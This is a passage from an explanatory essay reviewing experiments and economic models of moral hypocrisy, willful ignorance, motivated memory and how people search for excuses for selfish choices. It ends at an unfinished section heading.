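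This does not mean looking is bad for a person's reputation in the hidden-information game. Capraro and Kuilder's decision makers already knew which option was unfair, so the amounts could only tell them how much they would gain by being selfish and how much harm it would do. Someone who asks for that information may seem to be deciding whether the gain is large enough to justify being unfair.

In a second experiment, Capraro and Kuilder asked 213 people how generous they expected two others to be, one who said she looked into the consequences of such choices "very much" and one who said "very little". Just over half expected more generosity from the person who rarely looked, but 26% expected less, so someone using ignorance as an excuse could not be sure how it would look to others. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber on the hidden-information game itself, which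 found that ignorance can protect people from blame.

### A coin toss that people nearly always win

The psychologist Daniel Batson used a different kind of choice to study self-image. Participants assigned two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person they would never meet. One task came with a chance of a prize, and the other was dull. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) reports that 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task, although only one of them later called this moral. In another study, the researchers suggested tossing a coin. Ten of 20 participants did, and nine of them ended up with the better task. A fair coin would produce a result at least this favourable about once in 93 tries.

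In Batson's experiments, some participants who tossed a coin to decide who got the good task must have ignored the result or tossed again. They could have taken the good task without tossing, so the toss must have been worth something to them. People who tossed the coin and took the good task also rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without tossing. This suggests that the toss changed how they privately judged themselves, unless the higher ratings come only from people who won fairly and had every right to be pleased with themselves.

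Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested that possibility and found no support for it. In one experiment in the series, people who had fiddled the coin toss rated the morality of their decision at an average of 5.56 on a nine-point scale, significantly higher than people who had not used the coin. The fiddled toss seems to have made participants feel better about the procedure, even though it made the procedure no fairer to the other person.

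In a master's thesis, *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, Defever (2016) used Batson's materials with 161 students and filmed the coin tosses. Labels on the two sides of the coin showed who would get the good task, so nobody who lost could claim to have forgotten what heads meant. Of the 81 students who tossed the coin, 57 (70%) took the good task. The average moral ratings among students who took the good task were as follows.

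| How the student got the good task | Average rating (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Won the toss | 7.71 |
| Lost the toss and took it anyway | 5.06 |
| Took it without tossing | 4.32 |

The losers rated themselves far below the winners, so a sham toss did not make them feel they had acted fairly. They also rated themselves somewhat above the students who had taken the task openly, but this gap may be due to chance. The published averages imply that about 37 students lost the toss. Only 24 of those who tossed gave the good task away, so at least about a dozen losers must have kept it, and probably not many more did.

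Defever's figure for cheats (5.06) is close to Batson's (5.56). Together they suggest that the sham toss helps a little, without convincing people that they were fair. These self-ratings are weaker evidence than observers' guesses about someone else's choice, because they have no correct answer and so researchers cannot pay for accuracy. A participant who tossed the coin to impress the experimenter might rate herself generously for the same reason.

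### The mirror

In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) distinguished two ways in which people might appear moral to themselves while acting selfishly. They might misperceive what they did as moral, or they might avoid comparing it with their standards. Only the first involves a false belief about fairness, because people who avoid the comparison have not asked themselves whether they were fair.

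To make participants compare their conduct with their standards, the researchers placed some of them in front of a mirror. Earlier psychologists had found that seeing one's own face draws attention to gaps between the two, and that students cheated less on a test when they could see themselves. Participants who tossed the coin in front of the mirror took the good task only half the time, as expected from a fair toss.

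If the mirror works as the researchers think, its effect suggests that people could judge their conduct correctly all along, because someone who sincerely believed her toss was fair would have nothing to correct when she saw her reflection. The two earlier studies in the same paper also suggested that an important strategy is to avoid comparing one's conduct with one's moral standards.

But the mirror effect did not recur in Defever's experiment. The share of coin-tossers who took the good task was 68% with no mirror, 73% with one and 70% when mirrors surrounded the participant. Across the two mirror conditions, 38 of 53 took it, which is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 82%, above the 50% expected from a fair coin. Defever had expected the mirrors to work by making people feel watched, so the result counts against that explanation as well as Batson's. One thesis is not conclusive,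 but mirrors do not dependably make people honest.

*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies, with 256 participants in total, that give another reason to doubt that people fool themselves with the coin. In one, people agreed to let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. Someone who honestly intended to accept the outcome would not need that option. The researchers conclude that hypocrites do not deceive themselves. In the other two studies, hypocrisy was associated with valuing conformity, which suggests that hypocrites want to look moral to others.

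That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a person can prefer to keep a way out without admitting that she means to use it. Batson himself draws a different conclusion in *Moral masquerades* (2008), which defines moral hypocrisy as the goal of appearing moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral, and says that fully reaching this goal requires self-deception. The philosopher Maureen Sie (2015) argues that the findings may show how much people care about morality, since people who did not care would have no reason to deceive themselves about their motives. Her argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that people do deceive themselves. From the coin studies alone, it seems more likely that most cheats know roughly what they did and avoid thinking about it.

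### Hearing about the bonus first

Better evidence that self-interest can distort judgement comes from an experiment on financial advice. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client, and offered them a bonus for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the bonus before they evaluated the investments, and others learned about it afterwards but before making their recommendation. Advisers who knew about the bonus from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that earned it.

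By the time they made a recommendation, both groups had the same information and stood to gain the same bonus. The order would therefore not have changed the advice of someone who was willing to mislead the client for that amount, or of someone who ignored the bonus and recommended the better investment. The client saw only the recommendation, so the order could not affect what he thought of the adviser.

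The order does affect whether the adviser already has an opinion when she hears about the bonus. If she already prefers the investment without the bonus, she can earn the bonus only by recommending what she thinks is worse. If she has no opinion yet, she can give more weight to whatever favours the investment that pays her, such as its safety if it is the safer one or its possible returns if it is the riskier one. She can then recommend it and believe she is being honest.

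Suppose that 40 of 100 advisers would choose investment A on its merits, and that 20 of the other 60 would knowingly recommend it for the bonus. If all 100 hear about the bonus late, 60 will recommend A. If hearing about it early leads another 15 to decide that A is better, 75 will recommend it. The 20 who lie knowingly are in both totals, so the difference comes only from the 15 whose judgement the bonus changed.

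This result is harder to explain as a performance for others than a coin toss is. It also shows restraint, because some advisers who heard about the bonus late must have turned down money they would have earned if they had heard early. Ordinary carelessness doesn't obviously explain the difference either. An adviser who stops evaluating the investments because she has decided to take the bonus would presumably also take it if she heard about it late.

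The timing effect may instead reflect a desire for consistency. Some people may be willing to take the bonus when they have no opinion, but unwilling to contradict an opinion they already hold. They could recommend A without ever believing it was better. Their judgement would then be missing rather than distorted, much like that of a cheat who avoids comparing her conduct with her standards. Because a recommendation is an action, we cannot fully tell from it whether an adviser's judgement was distorted or never formed. The timing effect is still the best evidence here that an incentive can influence how people form a judgement, and not just what they do afterwards. Researchers have since let advisers choose when to learn about the incentive, which is more relevant to whether people seek such distortions.

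### Convenient beliefs about other people

Researchers can test for a distorted belief more directly by asking people what they believe and paying them for accuracy. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) did this in *Conveniently Upset* with a modified dictator game. Both players, an allocator and a seller, started with tokens they had earned. The allocator could take some of the seller's tokens, and the seller could accept a side payment in return for reducing the total available to the pair. An allocator who thought the seller had accepted the payment could feel justified in taking more.

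The researchers let some allocators take up to eight tokens and others only two. The sellers did not know about this difference and could not respond to it, so both groups of allocators should have had the same beliefs about them. But allocators who could take more took more, and were also more likely to believe that the seller had accepted a side payment. This happened even when there was a prize for accuracy.

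The prize gives allocators a reason to answer sincerely. An allocator who privately thought the seller was honest would reduce her chance of winning by claiming otherwise. She might still do so if she cared more about looking justified than about the prize, but answers are generally better evidence of what people believe when accuracy is rewarded.

Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a close variant of the original experiment with a larger sample and did not reproduce its main findings. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. If anything, allocators who could take more had a higher opinion of the sellers. FORRT's *Conveniently Upset*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists Verrina's study as a failed replication.

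Verrina changed some details of the design, so the effect could be real but depend on those details. He also considered two other replication efforts. One of them, *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2020), studied players who could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from harming them later. Such players have an obvious motive to believe that the opponent means harm. From the three studies, Verrina concludes that self-serving beliefs about others in strategic settings are "quite sensitive and hard to capture". The original finding is therefore poor support for the claim that people regularly persuade themselves that their victims deserve it.

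### Forgetting selfish choices

People may also protect their self-image after the choice by forgetting what they did. In *Motivated memory in dictator games* (2019), Saucet and Villeval had participants choose between pairs of payoffs and later recall how much the recipients had received. Participants remembered their altruistic choices better than their selfish ones. The difference disappeared when a computer selected the payoffs at random, so the selfish amounts were not harder to remember in themselves.

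When dictators misremembered an amount, their errors did not clearly tend to make them look more generous. They seem to have forgotten unwelcome choices without replacing them with flattering memories. Paying for accurate recall did not remove the difference in recall between selfish and altruistic choices.

Carlson and colleagues (2020) found a stronger effect in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*. Across five experiments, people tended to remember giving more than they had, even when the researchers paid them to remember accurately. This occurred mainly among people who had given less than they themselves considered fair, whether their standard was high or low, and it disappeared when people did not feel responsible for the unfair division. Simple forgetting could also produce overestimates, because someone who gave nothing can only err upwards, but it does not explain why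 responsibility should matter.

These two studies are more reliable than some better-known work on dishonesty. In 2021, *PNAS* retracted a 2012 paper claiming that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom, after other researchers found strong signs that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments. In 2018, Stanley, Yang and De Brigard asked participants to imagine committing unethical acts and failed to replicate a related claim, that people's memories of their own unethical acts become unusually vague.

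Selective memory works only after a choice, so it cannot explain why someone takes an excuse in the first place, but it may make the next selfish choice easier. A person who remembers giving $3 when she gave $1 thinks better of herself than her record supports, and may feel entitled to keep a little more next time.

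## How can a person deceive their own moral judgement?

A dictator who leaves the payoffs hidden so that she can keep an extra dollar knows what she is doing at the time. If she then judges herself, she should conclude that someone who really cared would have clicked the button to reveal the payoffs. Her ignorance should count against her almost as much as a knowing selfish choice, yet some people seem to find it a useful excuse. Grossman and van der Weele ask how ignorance can excuse someone who clearly chose it.

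Willful ignorance may not be a kind of self-deception, and the philosophy article *Willful ignorance and self-deception* argues against the common assumption that it is. A self-deceiver believes something her evidence does not support, whereas a dictator who hasn't clicked to see the recipient's payoff may correctly believe that there is an even chance she is hurting someone. She could still have too high an opinion of herself, though.

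Economists model moral self-deception in two main ways. In self-signalling models, people will give up money to think well of themselves, while in constraint models they want the money and morality limits how they may get it.

### Inferring one's own motives

In self-signalling models, people have to infer their own motives from what they do. Grossman and van der Weele credit Bodner and Prelec with the first formal version, which Bénabou and Tirole, among others, developed further. The model divides a person into a decision maker, who knows her own preferences, and an observer, who sees only her actions and what she knew when she acted. The observer can also represent the same person later, when she remembers what she did but not why.

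Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, point out that the theory depends on people not fully remembering their own motives. A person who remembered them perfectly would learn nothing new from her action, so she could not use it to impress herself. The models therefore assume that people are partly blind to their own motives, but do not explain why.

In a simple version, the decision maker chooses whatever gives the highest value of

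own payoff + θ × recipient's payoff + μ × self-image.

Here θ measures how much she values a dollar for the recipient compared with a dollar for herself, and μ measures how much she cares about her self-image. Her self-image is the observer's estimate of the probability that she is well motivated. She is well motivated if she would choose the fair option knowing the facts, even if her self-image did not depend on the choice.

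### A worked example

A dictator in the 2007 experiment might care nothing for the recipient (θ = 0) but want to think well of herself (μ = 2). Her self-image might be 0.8 if she looks and acts decently, 0.1 if she knowingly makes the selfish choice, and 0.6 if she takes option A without looking. These numbers are invented for illustration.

When she knows their interests conflict, choosing B raises her self-image by 0.7, which is worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to her. This is more than the dollar she gives up, so she chooses B and looks like someone who prefers fairness.

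If the payoffs are hidden, there is an even chance that A is better for both people. She has three plans to compare.

| Plan | Average payoff | Average self-image | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then choose what is better for the recipient | $5.50 | 0.80 | 7.1 |
| Look, then take A regardless | $6.00 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Take A without looking | $6.00 | 0.60 | 7.2 |

If she looks and acts decently, she gives up a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. Her self-image is only 0.2 higher than if she stays ignorant, and that gain is worth 40 cents to her, so she doesn't look. Looking and then always taking A is worse than staying ignorant, because half the time it would expose her as knowingly selfish.

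For a person who chooses it, ignorance is a compromise: she gives up little, but her self-image is lower than if she had acted decently. She can also truthfully tell herself that she would have been fair if she had known of a conflict. The abstract of *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, the published version of Grossman and van der Weele's paper, describes ignorance as an excuse that preserves the idea that the person would have acted well with full information.

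The example also suggests that, under its assumptions, only people who care a moderate amount about their self-image use ignorance as an excuse. With θ still at 0, someone whose μ is below about 1.4 values her self-image at less than a dollar, so she takes A even when she knows of a conflict. If μ is above 2.5, she finds out whether there is a conflict and acts decently. If μ is in between, she is fair when she knows the facts and selfish when she can avoid them.

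### What a consistent judge would conclude

A self-image of 0.6 is accurate only if 60% of the people who stay ignorant are well motivated. If they are, the observer overrates the dictator in the example, whose θ is 0, but underrates the well-motivated people who also didn't look, and these errors cancel out. So an observer who knows how each type of person behaves and follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, will be right on average. Bénabou and Henkel argue more generally that people who fully understand their own tendency to avoid information can make their self-image less informative, but not more flattering on average.

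It is not obvious, though, why 60% of the ignorant would be well motivated. At the 2007 payoffs, a well-motivated person has a θ above 0.25, since she would give up $1 for her own reasons to get the recipient $4 more. Under the assumptions of the example, she gains

2θ − 0.5 + 0.2μ

by looking and acting decently instead of taking A blindly. This is positive whenever θ is above 0.25, so no well-motivated person stays ignorant on purpose. The 60% must consist of people who overlooked the button or did not understand it. The deliberately ignorant dictator gets a good self-image because the observer cannot distinguish her from people who made an honest mistake.

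Bénabou and Henkel similarly suggest that people may be able to tell themselves they did not understand the situation or were not paying attention, which is harder after explicitly choosing not to share. They also suggest that ignorance may be easier to forget. Either explanation would fit the finding that far fewer people stay ignorant when they have to ask to.

The data suggest that 0.6 would be too generous. The rough estimate from the meta-analysis earlier was that about 45% of people who stay ignorant would have been altruistic had they known the payoffs. Among Feiler's students, at the original payoffs and even odds, the figure was four out of 20. Both figures may overstate the share who are well motivated, because some people are fair in the open only for the sake of their self-image. In the example, the dictator prefers ignorance only if it leaves her with a self-image above 0.55.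 She would look if she judged the ignorant by either figure, so if she stays ignorant, she must be judging them too kindly.

The example cannot show that real dictators do this, because its other numbers are invented too. But Bénabou and Henkel think there is good evidence that people are at least partly naive about their own self-deception. They might forget, for example, that they avoided information because they suspected it would be unwelcome. Such people can, on average, end up with too high an opinion of themselves.

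Much of that evidence concerns intelligence. In an experiment by Möbius and colleagues, participants took an IQ test and then received several signals about whether they had scored above the median, each with a 75% chance of being correct. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% after good news and to 25% after bad news, so her average belief stays at 50%. If she falls only to 40% after bad news, the average rises to 57.5%. Participants responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires and too little to bad news. They did not show this pattern when the signals were about a robot's performance, so it was not a general difficulty with bad news.

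Other results are less clear. Bénabou and Henkel cite an experiment by Coutts in which participants knew they would eventually learn their true scores and did not respond more strongly to good news than to bad. They also cite Hamman and colleagues, whose study is closer to morality and found that people who used fairly transparent excuses felt less responsible for the selfish outcomes they had caused. This suggests self-deception, but someone who shares a decision with an agent may be right to feel less responsible.

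### When ignorance can survive as an excuse

The worked example assumes the value of ignorance, but Grossman and van der Weele derive it from how everyone behaves. In the 2013 draft of their paper, a person can take an action that costs her *c*. With probability *p* it benefits others by *w*, which is larger than *c*, and otherwise it does no good. She can first find out whether it would help, at a cost of *k*. Most people have a θ between 0 and 1, and their self-image is the average θ of everyone who would have acted as they did. The rest care only about money.

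The draft also assumes that μ is smaller than *c*, so that nobody does good purely for self-image. The dictator in the worked example does, with a μ of 2 and a cost of 1, so the example illustrates the mechanism but falls outside the draft's model.

Their main result is that ignorance can serve as an excuse only if *p* is high enough and *k* lies in a range around zero, so information can be free, slightly costly or slightly subsidised. People with a θ below some threshold then stay ignorant and do nothing, while those above it find out and help if it does any good. Ignorance lowers a person's self-image, but knowingly acting selfishly lowers it further, because the only people who refuse to help when they know it would matter are those who care only about money.

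In one example, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, purely selfish people are too rare to matter, information is free, and *c* = 1, *w* = 4, *p* = 90% and μ = 0.8. Everyone with a θ below about 0.14 then stays ignorant and has a self-image of about 0.07, which is the group's average θ. Those who look have a self-image of about 0.57. A person with a θ of 0.1 gets a value of 0.056 from ignorance, 0.046 from looking and never helping, and −0.084 from looking and helping when it matters. She therefore stays ignorant, even though the observer knows what kind of person does so.

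The observer makes no mistake in this illustration, but the excuse gives people a self-image barely above zero and works only if *p* is at least 88%. At even odds, as in the 2007 experiment, someone could look, never help, and still pass for a good person half the time. That would be better for her self-image than ignorance. The draft proves that some threshold for *p* exists, but not that it is always below 50%. Whether it is depends on how altruism is distributed and how many purely selfish people look.

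The effect of *p* is also a problem for the theory. In the illustration, a lower *p* gives people more reason to look, because they are more likely to get a good self-image without sacrificing anything. But Feiler's fair-minded students looked less often when a conflict was unlikely. They may have thought a small risk wasn't worth checking, but that explanation doesn't involve self-image.

Explaining why people stay ignorant also doesn't fully explain why hiding the payoffs makes them more selfish. In the illustration, about 14% of people stay ignorant, fewer than the 15% who would refuse to help if they were certain that helping would matter. Grossman and van der Weele show that ignorance can be more common than open selfishness if people care enough about their self-image, the share of purely selfish people is neither too small nor too large, and most of those purely selfish people look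 at the payoffs.

Some purely selfish people look at the information because it is free and they are curious. Looking is therefore weaker evidence of altruism, so mildly altruistic people have less reason to do it. But when everyone has full information, purely selfish people all make the selfish choice, and mildly altruistic people are keen not to resemble them.

The evidence on whether selfish people look is mixed. In Grossman and van der Weele's timing experiment, most selfish dictators looked after choosing. But in Feiler's experiment, only six of the 22 openly selfish students looked before choosing when the odds were even. Some of these students may have been mildly altruistic people avoiding a test, so the result does not refute the model.

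The theory also allows a second equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, in which the observer thinks worse of ignorance than of knowing selfishness. People who care about their self-image then always look if the information is easy to get. Which pattern occurs is an empirical question, according to Grossman and van der Weele. Having two possible patterns might help explain why ignorance rates vary so widely in the studies Grossman and Hua reviewed, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

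### Morality as a limit

In Rabin's constraint model, people need to keep the probability of harm at or below their threshold, but they do not need to feel good about themselves. A consumer who starts below the threshold, like the grape buyer in the earlier example, would rather not know more. Rabin also works out what she will do if she starts above it.

Suppose her threshold is 40% and she thinks 70 of every 100 growers exploit their workers. Without more information, she buys nothing. If she could learn the truth about every grower, she would buy from the 30 good ones and do no harm. But she would do better with a lax certification scheme that approved all 30 good growers and 20 of the bad ones. Then 40% of the approved growers would exploit their workers, so she could buy from all 50. In general, if *q* is her initial belief and *y* her threshold, she can buy at most (1 − *q*)/(1 − *y*)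 of the time, which here is 0.3/0.6, or one half.

Her beliefs are accurate throughout, including her belief that an approved grower has a 40% chance of being exploitative. Her bias affects only what she chooses to learn.

Rabin proves that, whatever the costs of information, a consumer with a moral constraint is at least as likely to do harm as one with an equivalent moral preference. Complete freedom over what to learn can only make the consumer with the constraint more harmful and the one with the preference less harmful.

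This avoids having to explain how she could deceive herself about the facts, but she still has to ignore what she is doing. Rabin says he is uncomfortable with the idea that people do this with full awareness. We do not openly think, "I only need to turn over this piece of paper to learn what my choice will do, but I will leave it face down so that I feel justified." All his results therefore depend on the assumption of limited awareness, just as self-signalling models depend on the assumption of a divided self.

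### Choosing what a decent person might choose

Ridout's model applies when people know the facts but could reasonably rank their options in more than one way. A person has her own true ranking and a set of rankings that she thinks a good and reasonable person might hold. An option is acceptable if at least one ranking in that set puts it first. She chooses the acceptable option that she truly likes best.

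Suppose someone in the film experiment truly ranks film 1 alone first, film 2 alone second and film 1 with the disabled stranger third. She thinks a decent person could prefer either film but would never avoid the stranger when the film is the same. The rankings she finds acceptable are therefore those that place film 1 with the stranger above film 1 alone.

| Options | Which are acceptable | What she chooses |
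|---|---|---|
| Film 1 alone or film 2 alone | Both | Film 1 alone |
| Film 1 alone or film 1 with the stranger | Only film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger |
| Film 2 alone or film 1 with the stranger | Both | Film 2 alone |
| All three | Film 2 alone and film 1 with the stranger | Film 2 alone |

These choices form the cycle described earlier, although her true ranking never changes. The model also predicts, in the last row, that if all three options are available, she watches the worse film alone, even though she could watch the better one alone in the next room. No decent person would rank film 1 alone first when film 1 with the stranger was available, so adding film 1 alone to the other two options doesn't change her choice. A person who switched to sitting with the stranger when that option was added would contradict the model.

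Ridout's model is close to an earlier one by Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, in which people also need a rationale for what they do. Her model requires rationales to be complete and consistent rankings, which the earlier one does not, so hers rules out more behaviour and makes stronger predictions.

Ridout applies the same idea to Exley's lotteries. A decent person might be cautious or fond of risk, so a student can reason like a cautious person when the donation is risky and like someone fond of risk when her own payment is risky. But Ridout assumes that every acceptable ranking values a dollar for the charity at least as much as a dollar for oneself. Under that assumption, nobody could openly turn down a certain $12 donation in favour of $10 for themselves. The students in Exley's main sample required a donation of about $17 on average to give up $10, and many of the others refused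 even $30. The model can fit these choices only if its set of acceptable rankings is less demanding.

Ridout's model does not explain willful ignorance as easily. A fair-minded person who cares only about payoffs always looks when information is free. So staying ignorant is acceptable only if a decent person might have some other reason not to look, such as not wanting to bother.

### Wanting a good self-image or getting round a limit

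If people want a good self-image in the same way that they want money, they should be willing to trade one for the other. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech in which participants chose between money for themselves and the contents of an envelope, which held either a $10 donation or nothing. They could open the envelope before choosing. Slightly under half left it closed when opening it was free. The share was about 30% when leaving it closed cost 10 cents, and about 70% when opening it cost 10 cents. This looks like an ordinary demand curve, with people buying less ignorance as its price rises.

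However, constraint models also predict that people will pay for ignorance. In the earlier example, the grape buyer expected 0.4 from staying ignorant and 0.28 from learning the truth, so she would pay up to 0.12 not to know. If people differ in their thresholds and in how much they enjoy grapes, the number who pay will fall smoothly as the price rises. Willingness to pay therefore does not favour either family of models.

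The two accounts differ more clearly over whether people will do more than they think they must. A self-signaller may, because extra generosity improves her self-image. Someone who treats morality only as a constraint will do just enough to satisfy it, unless she also cares about the other person.

The explanations also differ over what happens when a more selfish option becomes available. In List's dictator game, giving nothing became the most common choice when dictators could also take a dollar from the recipient. Self-signalling can explain this because the most selfish people now take the dollar, which makes giving nothing look less bad.

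In Ridout's model, adding an option can never make an unacceptable one acceptable, because any ranking that puts giving nothing first when people can take money also puts it first when they can't. Ridout does allow the set of acceptable rankings to vary with the situation, so she could reply that the chance to take money changes people's view of what a decent person might do. But then this change explains the result, and her model does not explain why the change occurs.

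Feiler's experiment favours constraint models, because Rabin's threshold model fitted her students' choices better than a self-image model did. People may also differ in whether they want to feel generous or only to know that they have done nothing forbidden.

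## Do people search for excuses, and do any guard against them?

A person would do better choosing among several excuses than relying on whichever one she comes across, whether she wants a good self-image or only wants to stay within a moral limit. Most experiments offer only one excuse, but a few let participants keep gathering evidence, pick from several possible justifications, or pay to stay ignorant.

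### Drawing until the news is good

In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) let dictators gather as much evidence as they liked. In 2018, 496 people in Bonn each chose between two options without knowing which one would cost a stranger €4. For about half of them, one option also paid a €1.25 bonus, and they knew this option had a 35% chance of being the harmless one. The others made the same choice with no bonus.

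Before choosing, participants could draw balls from a virtual box of 100. The box held 60 white balls if the bonus option was harmless and 40 if it was harmful, and the rest were black. Each ball was put back after it was drawn, and the screen then showed the updated odds. One white ball raised the chance that the bonus option was harmless from 35% to 45%, while one black ball lowered it to 26%. Draws were free and unlimited, and participants could have become nearly certain by clicking for 30 seconds.

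Participants with a bonus were 25% less likely than those without one to stop at any given point when they had drawn more black balls than white, and 15% more likely to stop when they had drawn more white balls. The researchers made some participants draw at least once. After a white first ball, 21% of those with a bonus stopped, compared with 3% of those without. After a black first ball, 7% of those with a bonus stopped, compared with 12% of those without, a difference that could be chance.

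Participants searched briefly. The median number of balls drawn was six for those with a bonus and five for those without. When people could skip the evidence altogether, 15% of those with a bonus did so, compared with 7% of those without.

A person who searches in this way cannot change what the evidence will show on average, but she can choose when to stop. Suppose someone with no bonus draws until she is 80% sure either way. She will pick the wrong option 20% of the time, and will pick what would have been the bonus option 25% of the time. Someone with a bonus might instead draw until she is either 60% sure that the bonus option is harmless or certain that it isn't. She will reach 60% in about 58% of cases (0.35/0.60) and take the bonus. She will be wrong in 40% of those cases, so she will harm the stranger about 23% of the time. She takes the bonus option more than twice as often as the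 person without a bonus, but does only slightly more harm. Rabin's consumer with the lax certification scheme gains in the same way, and the same formula applies.

Participants offered a bonus harmed the stranger about as often as the others did, 32% of the time compared with 27%. The true effect could be anywhere from three percentage points less harm to 13 points more. Chen and Heese estimate that the figure would have been 38% if people offered a bonus had gathered evidence the way the others did. Some of those who kept drawing in the hope of good news evidently got more bad news and turned down the bonus. But 37 of the 224 who were offered a bonus and drew at least one ball took the bonus after mostly bad news, so they can't have needed much of an excuse.

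People who were not looking for an excuse could produce the same pattern if they found drawing slightly tedious. Suppose a participant cares about the stranger's money as much as her own. With €1.25 to gain and €4 of harm to avoid, she should take the bonus option whenever the chance that it is harmless is above about 34%. Without the bonus, the threshold is 50%. Another draw is most useful when the chance is near the threshold. After one white ball, the chance is 45%, so a participant with a bonus is well above her threshold and can stop, while one without a bonus is still close to hers. After two black balls, the chance is 19%, which is closer to the threshold with a bonus, so the participant with a bonus has more reason to continue.

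Chen and Heese made drawing nearly effortless to avoid this problem. Still, people with no bonus also stopped after about five draws, far short of certainty, so most participants must have grown impatient or decided that they knew enough. The experiment is good evidence that self-interest affects when people stop looking, but weaker evidence that they want a clear conscience. It also involved little self-deception about the facts, since most participants' stated beliefs matched the odds on the screen. *Motivated Information Acquisition* (Chen and Heese, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the tendency was stronger among people of above-median cognitive ability. That would make confusion an unlikely cause, but the later abstract leaves this result out.

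### Spare die rolls

In *Justified ethicality* (Shalvi, Dana and colleagues, 2011), participants rolled a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and earned money according to the number they reported. They could roll three times, supposedly to check that the die was legitimate, but only the first roll was meant to count. Their reports looked like the best of three rolls. People lied less when they could roll only once.

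Honest reports would average 3.5, with sixes 17% of the time. If everyone reported the best of three rolls, the average would be 4.96, with sixes 42% of the time. A mixture of honest people and liars who always report a six would also produce too many sixes, but one to five would be equally common. Under the best-of-three rule, 28% of reports would be fives and fewer than 1% would be ones. Reports that follow the best-of-three pattern suggest that many participants would lie only by reporting a number they had actually seen.

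They also seem to have searched only among the three rolls the experimenter had provided. Nobody could see under the cup, so they could have kept rolling until a six came up, which takes six rolls on average and only a few seconds. If they had, nearly all the reports would have been sixes.

According to Shalvi and colleagues, seeing a better number on a spare roll that did not count also made people regard it as less unethical to lie by reporting that number. The spare roll does not change the lie itself, so this is the kind of evidence the rating test requires. Bassarak (2017) points out that participants had both produced and seen the spare numbers, so it is unclear whether producing or seeing them provides the justification. If seeing a better number is enough, people do not need to search for an excuse, because one they came across by accident would work just as well.

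### What people will pay not to know

*The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (Serra-Garcia and Szech, 2022) reports the envelope experiment that Bénabou and Henkel describe. Participants could take $2.50, take an envelope with a 50% chance of holding a $10 donation, or open the envelope first. They had to pick one of the three, so ignorance was not the default. Each participant made this choice at nine prices for opening the envelope, from paying $2 to receiving $2.

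Results differed a good deal between participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and those at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. In the table, the share who opened the envelope and gave is the share who opened it multiplied by the share of openers who gave up the $2.50 when they found a donation.

| | Opening costs 10 cents | Opening pays 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk: opened | 18% | 55% |
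| Mechanical Turk: opened and gave | 16% | 28% |
| Karlsruhe: opened | 47% | 80% |
| Karlsruhe: opened and gave | 43% | 64% |

Replacing a 10-cent reward for looking with a 10-cent charge lowered the share who looked by more than 30 percentage points in both samples. Indifference could explain much of this drop, since someone who will keep the $2.50 either way will open the envelope to earn 10 cents and leave it closed to avoid paying 10 cents. The drop therefore may not mean that most people have a weak wish to stay ignorant.

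The donations help to separate the two. On Mechanical Turk, the change in price led another 37% of participants to open the envelope but only another 12% to give, so about two-thirds of the extra openers would keep the money even when they found a donation. In Karlsruhe, another 33% opened it and another 21% gave. About two-thirds of the extra openers there were people who would give if they knew that it mattered, and who would not pay 10 cents to find out. (These figures leave out anyone who gave the envelope without opening it.)

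The 45% of people on Mechanical Turk and 20% in Karlsruhe who turned down 10 cents to open the envelope are better evidence of a wish not to know. Across all nine prices, people on Mechanical Turk would pay an average of 40 cents to stay ignorant, while those in Karlsruhe would pay an average of 38 cents to find out. When the envelope held either $10 for the participant or nothing, people on Mechanical Turk would pay 83 cents to look inside, so they generally understood that the information was useful. But a few still chose not to look, which suggests that some of the ignorance in the donation version was also a mistake.

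Serra-Garcia and Szech attribute the payments to guilt. In their model, $2.50 is worth less to someone who knows that she turned down a real donation to get it. They estimate the average discount on Mechanical Turk at 28%, which makes the money worth about $1.80. Someone who would keep the money either way gets the full $2.50 of value by not looking. If she looks, the money is equally likely to be worth $2.50 or $1.80 to her, an average of $2.15, so she would pay up to 35 cents to keep the envelope closed. The people most willing to pay for ignorance were indeed those who preferred $2.50 to a certain $10 donation. Many of them were paying to feel better about a choice they would have made anyway, and so may fail the restraint test.

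Other people don't seem to find the excuse a good one either. In a separate group, 72% thought it morally inappropriate to take the $2.50 without opening the envelope. Telling new participants that most people thought so had no significant effect on how many looked.

### How small these searches are

None of these experiments asked participants to think up an option of their own. In Bonn they had two options and drew about six balls, the die-rollers had three numbers to choose from, and the owners of the envelopes chose whether to look at one fact. The searches took seconds or cost cents. A plan with ten steps and five possibilities at each step has nearly ten million versions. No participant searched anything like that many options for the one that her own moral judgement would rate highest.

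The difference in scale matters because people can find a better excuse when they have more to choose from. The highest of three die rolls averages 4.96 and the highest of ten averages 5.8, although only the first roll counts.

People may search more widely outside the laboratory, where they can use their imagination. Effron (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, suggests that imagined alternatives are even more useful for motivated reasoning than facts. People have to observe facts, but they can make up as many alternatives as they like, and nobody can rerun history to prove them wrong. A driver who scrapes a parked car and leaves no note can tell himself that its owner would have done the same. This plausibly explains where excuses come from, but not how many a person tries before settling on one.

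### Advisers who choose what to learn first

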